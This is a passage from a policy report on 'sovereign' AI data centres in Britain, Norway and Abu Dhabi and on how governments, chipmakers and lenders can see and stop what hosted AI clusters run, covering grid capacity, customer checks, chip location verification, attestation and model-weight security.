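OpenAI, Nscale and the British government have all described projects of this kind as "sovereign" or used a similar term. Announcing Stargate UK in 2025, OpenAI argued that its models should be able to run on British hardware for work in which jurisdiction matters, such as public services, finance and national security. There is a reasonable case for this. Norway can inspect a cluster at Narvik, demand its customer list and decide whether it gets more power, but it has no such powers over a cluster in Texas. A local cluster can also keep a country's data within its borders in ordinary use, and a government can seize machines on its own territory in an emergency.

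The European Commission has a stricter standard in mind. Its June 2026 proposal reflects concern that Europe depends on a few foreign cloud companies, wherever their servers are, and the Commission reported that EU providers' share of the European cloud market had fallen from about 29% in 2017 (Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026)). France's cyber security agency already applies such a standard in SecNumCloud, its certificate for sensitive cloud services. To qualify, a provider must have its head office in the EU and limit the share that non-European companies can own.

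In June 2026, British MPs voted 255 to 77 against an amendment that would have required the government to publish a strategy on digital sovereignty, covering foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Britain still has no legal test that Nscale would have to pass before calling itself sovereign.

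The stricter view is more convincing for anyone who buys AI services. If an American company controls the data and the model, hosting them in Norway gives buyers very little protection from American orders, and replacing Nscale with a Norwegian landlord wouldn't change that. If the French lab Mistral instead rented the same chips at Narvik and ran its own model on them, the US government would have far less power over the data and the service, although it could still restrict the supply of new chips.

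## What do host governments give these providers, and what do they get?

Host governments give these providers planning help, access to electricity and a lot of publicity. The British and Norwegian governments have so far received mostly promises in return. No published agreement appears to give either government reserved chips, shares in the provider or a right to know what a frontier lab runs. Abu Dhabi is in a stronger position because a member of its ruling family controls G42 and its government is a G42 customer.

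| Kind of backing | Case | What the provider gets | What the public side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and grid help | Britain's AI Growth Zones | Faster planning, help with connections, cheaper power in some regions | Local tax revenue and promised jobs |
| Prepared sites | France, from 2025 | Land with a route to a grid connection | A memorandum from Fluidstack, which later pulled out |
| Public purchase | Abu Dhabi's cloud agreement with Microsoft and Core42 | Steady revenue | Cloud services on terms that are not public |
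| Public ownership | G42; Nordkraft's venture with Nscale in Narvik | Capital, power and local staff | Control in Abu Dhabi, a share of the business in Narvik |
| Diplomatic sponsorship | US–UK technology agreement; OpenAI's agreements with countries | Publicity and introductions | Investment pledges and, in Britain, some technical information |

The table omits state loans and guarantees because none from Britain or Norway to Nscale or Fluidstack are publicly known. Google provides the guarantee behind Fluidstack's American leases.

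### Land, planning and cheaper power

The British government introduced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 for sites that could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030. Developers there get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. In November 2025 the government promised electricity discounts from April 2027. These are worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more than the grid can carry south. A 100-megawatt data centre there running for 8,000 hours a year would save up to £19.2 million.

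Local councils in the English zones are set to keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years, according to EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026). If a data centre added £10 million a year and the council would otherwise have kept half, the council would gain £5 million a year and central government would lose the same amount. Donald Campbell of the campaign group Foxglove objects that national services could bear this cost. The money gives councils a good reason to approve data centres, but it doesn't give them a say in what the tenants do.

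In October 2026, UK ministers were considering a "covenant" that would force data centres to invest in the communities around them, instead of relying on their promises to do so (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*).

At its AI summit in February 2025, the French government presented 35 sites that it considered suitable for data centres, and the national grid company offered a faster route to very large connections. Fluidstack's one-gigawatt campus was among the projects announced there. Fluidstack later withdrew, but France probably lost little beyond the announcement, because another developer can use a prepared site.

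### Buying capacity and owning part of the business

In March 2025 Abu Dhabi's government agreed to have Microsoft and Core42 build a sovereign cloud for its public services, as part of a three-year digital strategy worth 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion). A customer of that size can ask for audits, security checks and notice of changes, but outsiders don't know whether Abu Dhabi did.

A government that buys a finished AI service gets much less than one that rents a computing cluster. Britain's Ministry of Justice, for example, agreed in October 2025 to provide ChatGPT to about 2,500 staff. The ministry can set terms for its own data, but it hasn't rented a cluster and has no obvious claim to information about one.

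In Narvik, the public sector is involved through Nordkraft, a regional energy company whose largest owner is the municipality. Nordkraft and Nscale have formed a joint venture, Nordscale Operations, to manage the data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Nordkraft also controls the power connection. Its subsidiary Nordkraft Industrinett had reserved 230 megawatts from the national grid for industry at Bjerkvik, in Narvik municipality. By December 2025 it had allotted 130 megawatts of this to Aker and Nscale's joint venture, according to a licence decision by the energy regulator NVE (2025). That would cover the 108 megawatts that lenders have agreed to finance, but not the further 115 they may finance later as well.

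Nordkraft, a largely municipal company, therefore supplies the connection and shares in the business that uses it. Its staff will know how much power the halls draw and probably who enters them. But managing a building doesn't normally show them which model the tenant is training, and Nordkraft would lose income if it raised a concern that led to the site closing.

France has gone further towards ownership. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a founding partner in a 1.4-gigawatt campus planned near Paris, together with the Emirati fund MGX, Nvidia and the French lab Mistral.

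### Diplomatic sponsorship

Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It is a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Around the signing, American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

Nscale gained prestige from the visit. On 16 September the British government called it "British firm Nscale" in two press releases, one about OpenAI and one about Microsoft, as Computer Weekly noted. Britain's gain was less secure. Three months later the US government suspended work under the agreement because of other trade disputes, so it could now use a deal meant to bring in investment as bargaining leverage.

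OpenAI's agreements with countries also vary in what they commit each side to. Generally, the host helps with land, power and permits, while OpenAI helps arrange a data centre and offers its models to public bodies. OpenAI has also asked partner governments to invest in Stargate elsewhere, and the UAE agreed. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary. OpenAI said it would explore investing in British infrastructure and share technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

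The information sharing helps oversight more than anything else Britain got from these deals. But it doesn't depend on hosting, since the institute also tests models from Anthropic, which has no known cluster in Britain.

The companies behind Stargate Norway, in Narvik, promised to offer surplus capacity to public and private users across the Nordic countries, Britain and northern Europe, and to work with universities in the region, according to Converge Digest. "Surplus" presumably meant capacity the main tenant didn't want. There is no public sign that Microsoft, which rents the site in OpenAI's place, took over the promise.

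### What ministers announced and what Britain has

In January 2025 a government press release described Nscale as "one of the UK's leading AI companies". Computer Weekly pointed out that the company was then about eight months old and had not yet had to file accounts. Nscale had no record of building data centres in Britain, though ministers may have had private information about its prospects.

| Announcement | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
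|---|---|---|
| Nscale's British plans, January 2025 | $2.5 billion over three years; Loughton running by late 2026; several modular data centres begun in 2025 | No Nscale data centre running in Britain |
| Microsoft at Loughton, September 2025 | More than 23,000 chips | No tenant; grid power in the 2030s |
| Stargate UK, September 2025 | Up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with more later | On hold |
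| North East AI Growth Zone, September 2025 | Up to £20 billion of investment | The figure was an estimate, not committed money |
| Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, August 2026 | £300 million and more than 3,400 jobs | Too recent to judge |

Nscale has installed none of the chips promised for Loughton and Stargate UK. In fairness to the government, Loughton was never large enough to be a Growth Zone, and other developers may still fill the zones.

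The £20 billion is harder to defend. The technology department said the figure was its estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, in reply to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. That is a reasonable way to estimate how much a site could hold, but it doesn't show that anyone intends to spend the money. According to EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026), the region had approved ten large data centres six months before the zone existed, and nobody had planned any more. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised on the campaign group's report and is not a neutral reviewer, but the explanation of the £20 billion came from the department itself.

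Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, also found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or trade associations. Ministers met no environmental charities and two community groups, both after choosing those groups' areas as zones. The government had held no national consultation on the policy, and its working group on sustainability met once in 17 months.

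Spotlight on Corruption called for a pause on new zones and AI data centres. Less than two weeks later, the growth minister said building would continue and called the projects "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

The job figures also need care. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) reports that the zone will "support" 3,400 jobs, which can include jobs in construction and at suppliers. Norway has better figures for finished sites. Teige (2026), in *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*, cites the research foundation Fafo's finding that two of the country's largest data centres each provided between 80 and 220 full-time jobs in operation, including staff of customers and suppliers. Fafo also found that the biggest sites employed the fewest people per megawatt.

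### What Narvik takes from the northern grid

The most valuable thing Norway has given Nscale is a place on the grid. If the 230-megawatt campus at Narvik runs at full power for 8,000 hours a year, it will use:

230 MW × 8,000 hours = 1.84 million MWh, or 1.84 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The area north of Svartisen, a glacier just above the Arctic Circle, now uses about 14 TWh a year. The Narvik data centre would add 13% to that, and the later 290 megawatts would bring the increase to about 4.2 TWh, or 30%. Arne Holm is probably referring to this when he writes in the opinion piece *Data Centre* that the plans for Narvik correspond to almost a third of the Arctic's energy consumption.

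The region now produces about 20 TWh of electricity in a normal year, 6 TWh more than it uses. Narvik and the gas plant at Melkøya, which is switching from its own gas turbines to the grid, will together reduce that surplus by 4.5 TWh, according to *Svar på brev* (2026), a letter to NVE from Statnett, the state-owned grid operator. Electricity currently flows south out of the region about 80% of the time, but by 2030 it could flow north into the region that often.

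A cold, windless week in winter is a bigger worry than the yearly total. Heating demand would peak, the wind turbines would stop, and the far north would depend on a few hydropower stations and, most of the time, just two power lines from outside the region. Statnett thinks it may sometimes have to make customers use less power.

Nscale is one cause of the strain on the grid, but Melkøya is a larger one. Nscale's Narvik site and Melkøya together account for 580 megawatts of new demand, so if Narvik takes 230, Melkøya takes 350. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, has also noted that the grid's limits have been known for a long time.

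In April 2026 Statnett stopped reserving capacity for new large industrial customers north of Svartisen. Customers kept their existing reservations, about 1,150 megawatts in all, as Statnett's *Svarbrev* (2026) confirms. About 30 industrial projects had no prospect of connection, according to High North News' *Announces Major Measures to Tackle the Power Crisis in Northern Norway*. The mining company Sydvaranger, near the Russian border, shelved its plan for early electrification after learning that it might have to wait until around 2040. Fish farming, transport and the armed forces also need more power, and the shortage has affected even the submarine base at Ramsund, according to Moja Norwegia's *What's Next for Electricity in Norway?*.

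The queue rules gave ministers no way to judge whether an American company's AI cluster was a better use of the power than a mine or a fish-processing plant, though supporters of data centres can answer that Nscale joined under the same rules as everyone else. When NVE licensed the cables and transformers at Bjerkvik, it looked at their effects on nature, reindeer herding and landslides. It skipped an outside consultation because it expected the equipment to have little effect and the municipality had already approved the site.

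Other customers may also pay more for electricity. The consultancy Menon Economics calculated for the government that growth in data centres could raise the price by 5 to 11 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2035, Teige reports. A household that uses 16,000 kilowatt-hours a year at market prices would pay 800 to 1,760 kroner more. Menon assumed that nobody builds new power stations in response, so the increase may well be smaller.

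### Norway tries to attach conditions

Data centres' demand for grid capacity across Norway explains why the government changed its mind. As of 9 November 2026, they had 800 megawatts connected to the grid, 4,200 reserved and 9,100 in the queue, according to Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*. The total of 14,100 megawatts is more than half of the 25,000 that Norway uses at its peak. But the risk-assessment company DNV expects developers to complete only about 12% of the projects within ten years.

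Ministers had long resisted choosing between power customers. Stortinget's committee report *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* describes a proposal from members of parliament for a licensing system in which data centres would have to show their benefit to society and disclose their owners and customers. In June 2026 the energy minister, Terje Aasland, rejected the idea of politicians deciding which industries get power first (Solberg, *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen*, 2026). In August the digitalisation minister still opposed licences because she thought they would create bureaucracy and weaken investment (Tu.no, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026).

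By November the government wanted licences after all. On the day it announced this, Statnett paused new reservations for data centres nationwide until 1 August 2027 at the latest. The pause also stops new applications for technical approval, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Statnett says large data centres can change their power use quickly enough to destabilise the grid. A reservation is not enough to get a project connected. *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 24 reservations due before August can go ahead as normal. Aasland told parliament that up to 900 megawatts could still connect during the pause.

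On 3 December five parties with a majority in parliament agreed on a plan, which parliament was due to consider on 11 December. It includes:

- a study of a permit system, which one of the parties says must be ready before the pause ends
- a study of a fee for large unused reservations, which a developer would lose by abandoning its project
- a study of whether data centres should build or pay for new power production, or free up power that others use, possibly from 2027

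Microsoft supports a fee or deposit but warns that new power stations could take so long to build that the production condition would in effect stop new data centres. Microsoft is partly protecting its own interests, but it is probably right about the timing. Tore Strandskog of the employers' federation NHO argues in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* that a fee and stricter readiness requirements could clear the queue in months, while licensing would take years. Statnett already requires projects to show readiness and progress to keep their place in the queue.

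A fee would remove speculators, but Norway still wouldn't know how the remaining data centres use their chips. To find out, it would have to include something like the earlier proposal on openness about customers in its permits. The government plans to give permits on the basis of "social usefulness", which it hasn't defined yet. The digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said that a data centre running health and tax services clearly qualifies and one mining cryptocurrency doesn't, but that the line between them is hard to draw. A frontier lab's cluster falls somewhere in between, because it might serve Norwegian hospitals one month and train a model for an American company the next.

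### Does backing give a government leverage?

A government that has promoted a provider has reasons to be lenient with it. A scandal would embarrass the ministers who praised the company, and strict conditions might drive away investment they have already announced. People also move between government and AI companies. Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 ministers and senior civil servants whom AI companies hired in two years. Its figures show who had access to ministers, but they don't include a case in which a regulator was lenient with a company.

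Karianne Tung, then Norway's digitalisation minister, laid the foundation stone at Narvik in November 2025 and said the site would safeguard "our national security", according to Holm. Five months later the intended tenant changed from OpenAI to Microsoft, and nothing on the public record suggests the government had any say. Tung's ministry kept opposing licences until at least August. This may have been sincere economic policy rather than a favour to Nscale, but the effect on Nscale was the same.

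Regulators have been less accommodating than ministers. NVE threatened Nscale with a fine over a missing heat analysis less than a year after the ceremony at Narvik. Statnett, though state-owned, stopped new reservations of grid capacity while ministers were still trying to attract data centres. In Britain, government support did not get Nscale's Loughton site connected in time. Political backing is less likely to weaken oversight when a separate body makes the decisions, but a regulator can enforce only the duties politicians have given it.

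Supporters of public ownership or purchasing argue that these give a government powers that regulation does not. A shareholder can demand accounts and may appoint directors, and a customer can refuse to pay if the provider breaks the contract. In Norway, the governing Labour Party wants to consider state ownership of especially useful projects, according to its *Norge trenger datasentre*. Parties to its left want the authorities to be able to demand Norwegian control.

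These powers have limits. Suppose the British government rents 2,500 of the 50,000 chips at Millbrook, the invented site. It can insist on inspecting the building and being told about security failures, but it would not normally learn what a frontier lab does with the other 47,500. If it bought a tenth of the neocloud instead, it might get a seat on the board, but directors usually owe the company confidentiality, so its director couldn't simply pass what they learned to a regulator.

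G42 is an extreme case of government ownership. Through Sheikh Tahnoon, Abu Dhabi can learn almost anything about the company and change its direction. But because he also helps make AI policy, outsiders have no independent overseer to rely on.

When a government sets its conditions probably matters more than what kind of backing it gives. Before Millbrook has power, the neocloud can't earn anything, so ministers who arrange the connection could ask for a list of tenants, a yearly audit and notice of any change. Once a hyperscaler has moved in, the ministers' main remaining threat is to cut the power, which would close a project they had celebrated and might bankrupt the company.

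Norway gave up most of its bargaining power over Nscale's Narvik site when the company got its place on the grid. The state keeps only a narrow power to displace a grid customer for national security reasons. The energy ministry, Energidepartementet, has consulted on refunding what displaced customers paid towards the grid.

Nscale will need Norway's help again. According to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026), the company wanted in June 2026 to build a data centre of up to one gigawatt at Hemnes, south of Svartisen, where the queue for grid connections is so full that other projects would have to drop out first. On 2 December it took an option on a 360-megawatt project at Bjerkreim in the south-west, which is also waiting for a connection. The government could require Nscale to disclose its tenants at both sites, and ask for the same terms at Narvik while the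 company still needs its help.

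## Who can see what a hosted cluster is used for, and who can stop it?

Normally only the frontier lab knows which model it is training on a hosted cluster. The host knows who its direct customer is and how heavily the chips are being used. The lender knows what it has financed, and governments rely mostly on what these companies tell them. The host could cut the power within minutes, but its contract gives it good reason not to. The US government can stop the next delivery of chips and give orders to an American lab, but it cannot directly switch off chips already running abroad.

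### What each party can see

At Millbrook, an invented British site with 50,000 chips, the lab's engineers can see all of their own work, including the code, data and model. If the lab rents through a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler can see the lab's account, its bill and how many chips the lab uses.

The neocloud can monitor the machines it hosts. Chip operators already track the power use and temperature of each GPU, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group. Operators can also count the chips in use and measure network traffic. Encryption hides what the traffic contains but not its volume or destination.

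These readings give clues about the type of work. A classic training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night and sends a lot of data between them but little outside. Traffic from a finished model rises during its users' day and falls at night. If Millbrook drew a steady 90 megawatts for two months with almost no outside traffic, its engineers could guess that somebody was training a model, but not what the model was for. That guess is getting harder to make because in newer training methods a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, which looks more like serving users.

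Nvidia knows its direct buyers, but many chips pass through server makers, distributors and a large network of small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). After delivery, Nvidia depends largely on what customers choose to share. Its GPUs can already gather the telemetry needed to check their location, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

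In Norway, the authorities can demand the names of a data centre's direct customers, and the grid operator knows how much power the site uses. The US government has export filings and licence applications, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these give a total of past shipments and don't show what is in a building today.

A lender sees the borrower's accounts, a list of the equipment, and whatever else the loan agreement calls for. At Glomfjord in Norway, the loan for ByteDance's chips reportedly required Nscale to monitor how the customer used them. The lenders may therefore have been entitled to better information about that cluster than any government had.

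### Who can stop it, and how fast

The speeds in this table are estimates, and they assume that the party has already decided to act.

| Party | Can normally see | Can halt | How fast | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Its model, data, code and chips | Its own work | Minutes | Its own decision |
| Hyperscaler in between | The lab's account, chip use and bills | The lab's access | Minutes | Contract, or a legal order |
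| Neocloud | Direct customer, active chips, power, volume of traffic | Power, network and machines | Minutes | Physical control, within the limits of its contract |
| Nvidia | Direct buyers and shared telemetry | New deliveries and support | Days to weeks | Sales contracts |
| Host government (Norway) | Direct customers on request, power use, the site | The site's power or operation | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Security, energy and criminal law |
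| US government | Shipments, licence applications, a lab's records by legal order | New chips, an American lab's services | Days | The EAR, national security orders |
| Lender | Accounts, equipment, agreed reports | The next instalment, later the equipment | Weeks to months | Loan agreement |

The neocloud can physically shut down a cluster fastest but has little reason to do so. Two customers account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value, and a provider that cut off a tenant without grounds in the contract would probably owe damages. In Abu Dhabi the host and the government are hard to separate, because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42. He could probably have a cluster shut down the same day, though no public rule sets out when he may do so.

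Nvidia influences sites mostly before they open. *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige) reports that Nvidia has kept a say over deliveries to a project in northern Norway. In November, Nvidia also warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new US rule (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Growing neoclouds can hardly ignore this warning because Nvidia is their main supplier.

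The US government can restrict exports quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, a chip designed for China, needed an export licence with immediate effect. Chips already abroad are harder to control. If someone exported them illegally, the EAR forbid anyone who knows this from using, servicing or financing them. That could make a cluster unusable for any company that wants to stay on good terms with the US government, but BIS would first have to establish the violation. Lenders and data-centre operators can now face enforcement too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

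To stop a use that is dangerous but legal, the US government would have to act through the lab. It did this in June 2026, when Anthropic cut access to two models to comply with a national security order. Neither a chip licence nor a hosting company seems to have played any part.

Lenders are unlikely to intervene over safety. The rent repays their loan, so they need the cluster to run. They would mainly worry about uses that put the equipment or the contract at legal risk.

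### Identifying the customer

The simplest way for an overseer to see more is to require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks must. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed this for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, and it would not have covered a British neocloud renting out its own machines.

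Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security leaves these checks to the provider and learns a customer's name mainly when someone applies for a licence.

BIS asked for more information in January 2026, when it opened the way for some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. An applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and list any of the buyer's remote users who are in, or have a parent headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A data centre in Norway can take far more powerful chips for Microsoft without any such list.

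Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the names of the customer's owners, directors and major shareholders, screen them against US restriction lists with commercial software and file a signed statement with BIS. Independent auditors could test whether exporters do this properly. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors and has limited resources itself, although the administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027.

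The software can find only links that appear in company registers and similar records. A second check compares the customer's declared use with its line of business, and might catch a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips. But a careful buyer would set up a front company in a business that better fits the declared use, and Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low.

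Customer checks also stop one layer down, like Norway's customer records. At Narvik, only Microsoft can find out who is using its cloud.

### Reporting large training runs

A US executive order of October 2023 called for companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to disclose the location of very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no similar federal duty appears to have replaced it. In the EU, a lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Because the notice goes to the Commission and concerns the model, the country that hosts the cluster may never see it.

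A host could report instead. Under what Avellar and Grunewald call a compute provisioning audit, a provider would use its billing records and logs to calculate how much computing each customer had done:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the customer actually achieves. Suppose a lab rents 10,000 Nvidia B200s at Millbrook for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. The neocloud can't measure utilisation, so it assumes 40%:

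2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ × 10,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than twice the EU threshold. If the chips ran at 15%, the total would be about 8.7 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. Neither figure shows whether the lab used the chips to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer questions from the public.

The audit is better at showing what a customer could not have done. For example, a lab that rented 500 B200s for a month could not have trained a frontier model on them.

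A customer could defeat the audit by splitting an order among providers, unless the providers shared information, as banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two reports a year, so a 90-day training run could also end before anyone outside the companies read about it. In late 2026 the audit was still a proposal.

### Checking where the chips are

The location check that G42 could use in Abu Dhabi measures how long a chip takes to reply to messages from trusted servers. The chip signs each reply with a cryptographic key built into its hardware to prevent another machine from answering in its place.

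Engineers have made a rudimentary version of location verification work on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version for its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million, and the network of servers another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An earlier proposal from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, was cheaper: the summary of *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

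A smuggler could fool the check by routing messages over unusually fast private fibre, which would make a distant chip seem nearer, or by taking over one of the trusted servers. The check also can't find chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because chips have to be running to reply. US authorities have partly addressed this by secretly putting trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

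*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, compares ways to locate chips and recommends timing messages between chips and servers, backed by physical inspections. It concludes that this approach would generate useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. CSET also recommends that a single body know where each chip should be, even after several sales, and that a certified third party run the servers. Using a third party seems wise because a chipmaker that ran the servers itself would be collecting evidence against its customers.

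Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a data centre with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Checking serial numbers alone would not have exposed the dummy servers, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works.

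Another idea is to make owners bring the chips to the inspector. BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 5% of a site's chips had gone missing, a request for 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A request for ten would do so only about 40% of the time. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs), so the extra work might be manageable. It would be more disruptive with GB300s because several share one liquid-cooled tray.

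Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive test, in which machines regularly confirm that their usual neighbouring machines are still there. It would detect someone removing a few servers, but not someone moving the whole cluster.

Remote use remains the biggest gap in oversight of hosted clusters. ByteDance's 2,304 chips at Glomfjord would have passed a daily location check, because they were where Nscale said they were. Supporters and critics of location checks agree that the checks don't show how a chip is being used. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports them, promises that they would not reveal what model a chip is training. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* cites the same limit as a reason to doubt their value, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American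 company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed messages, on-site audits or one of several other methods.

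Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal background, objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits. The Super Micro case suggests the criticism is fair, because predictable visits give a smuggler time to prepare. With the one-year limit, if the bill became law in December 2026, the duty might not begin until December 2027. Nscale expects its next 66,000 chips at Sines to start arriving around then, so some could arrive before the requirement takes effect and others after.

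The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is easy to believe because Nvidia is already developing a location check.

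The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself, including rented access. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Act would give controls a firmer legal basis than the November rule, which works through licences for the chips, and might let BIS regulate a rental even when no chip moved or changed its use. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

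Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act's best chance was the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to it (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support made passage more likely, but the final text was still being negotiated.

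### Can hardware prove what a machine runs?

Hardware attestation comes closest to showing what a cluster is doing. When a machine starts, its chips compute a digital fingerprint of the software they load and sign it with their built-in keys. Someone outside the data centre can then compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do this for their own low-level software, mainly so that tenants can check that the host hasn't tampered with the machine.

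An overseer could in principle use the same method to check the tenant. Suppose a lab tells a regulator that it uses 5,000 chips at Millbrook only to serve a model that has passed safety tests. The lab gives the regulator fingerprints of the serving program and the model, and the machines regularly produce signed records of what they have loaded. If an engineer replaced the model with an untested one, the fingerprint would change.

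Fingerprinting works much better for serving a model than for training one. A model in training changes at every step, so no fixed fingerprint can describe it. A fingerprint of the training program wouldn't reveal what data the lab used or what the finished model could do. The regulator would also need to know about every machine, because a lab could run the approved program on 5,000 chips and something else on another 5,000.

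A host's physical access to its servers is a further problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the secure modes of Intel and AMD processors. With physical access to a server's memory and equipment that cost under $1,000, they extracted the keys that sign attestation statements. They could then make an unprotected machine appear protected, including in systems that use Nvidia's secure mode. At a rented site, the neocloud's engineers have the same physical access. Attestation could therefore help to check a tenant if the host is honest, but it is weak evidence if the host and tenant might work together.

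No law in the United States, Britain, Norway or the EU appears to require a data centre to prove in this way what it runs. The committee's text of the Chip Security Act covers detecting the diversion of chips to forbidden places, not what tenants run on them.

### Model weights on rented machines

A lab that runs a model at a hosted site has to put a copy of the model's weights there. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

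The neocloud's engineers, guards and repair contractors can usually reach the machines. Encrypted disks don't protect the weights while the model is running. Nvidia's secure mode provides much of that missing protection, but it is vulnerable to physical attacks like *TEE.fail*.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels that are still a common reference. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The upper levels require few copies of the weights, strict limits on who can access them, and isolated machines. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would need help from governments.

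Security levels 4 and 5 are harder to reach at a rented foreign site because it adds another copy of the model weights to protect, and the people with physical access work for another company. Those levels are also meant to stop attacks by states, and the host state can enter the building under its own laws. This added risk is probably small in Norway, an American ally with independent courts. It is probably larger in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser controls the company that owns the building.

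Labs say more about how they protect their weights than about where they keep them. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days with a limit of 10 megabits a second, which gives the lab time to notice. Such a limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so encryption and guards are also needed.

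Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a list of the sites that hold its weights. Microsoft says it uses chips in the UAE to offer models from both labs. A chip needs a copy of at least part of a model to serve it, so some of the weights appear to be in the Gulf already. Those chips are in Microsoft's own data centres, which is safer than leaving the weights with a local operator.

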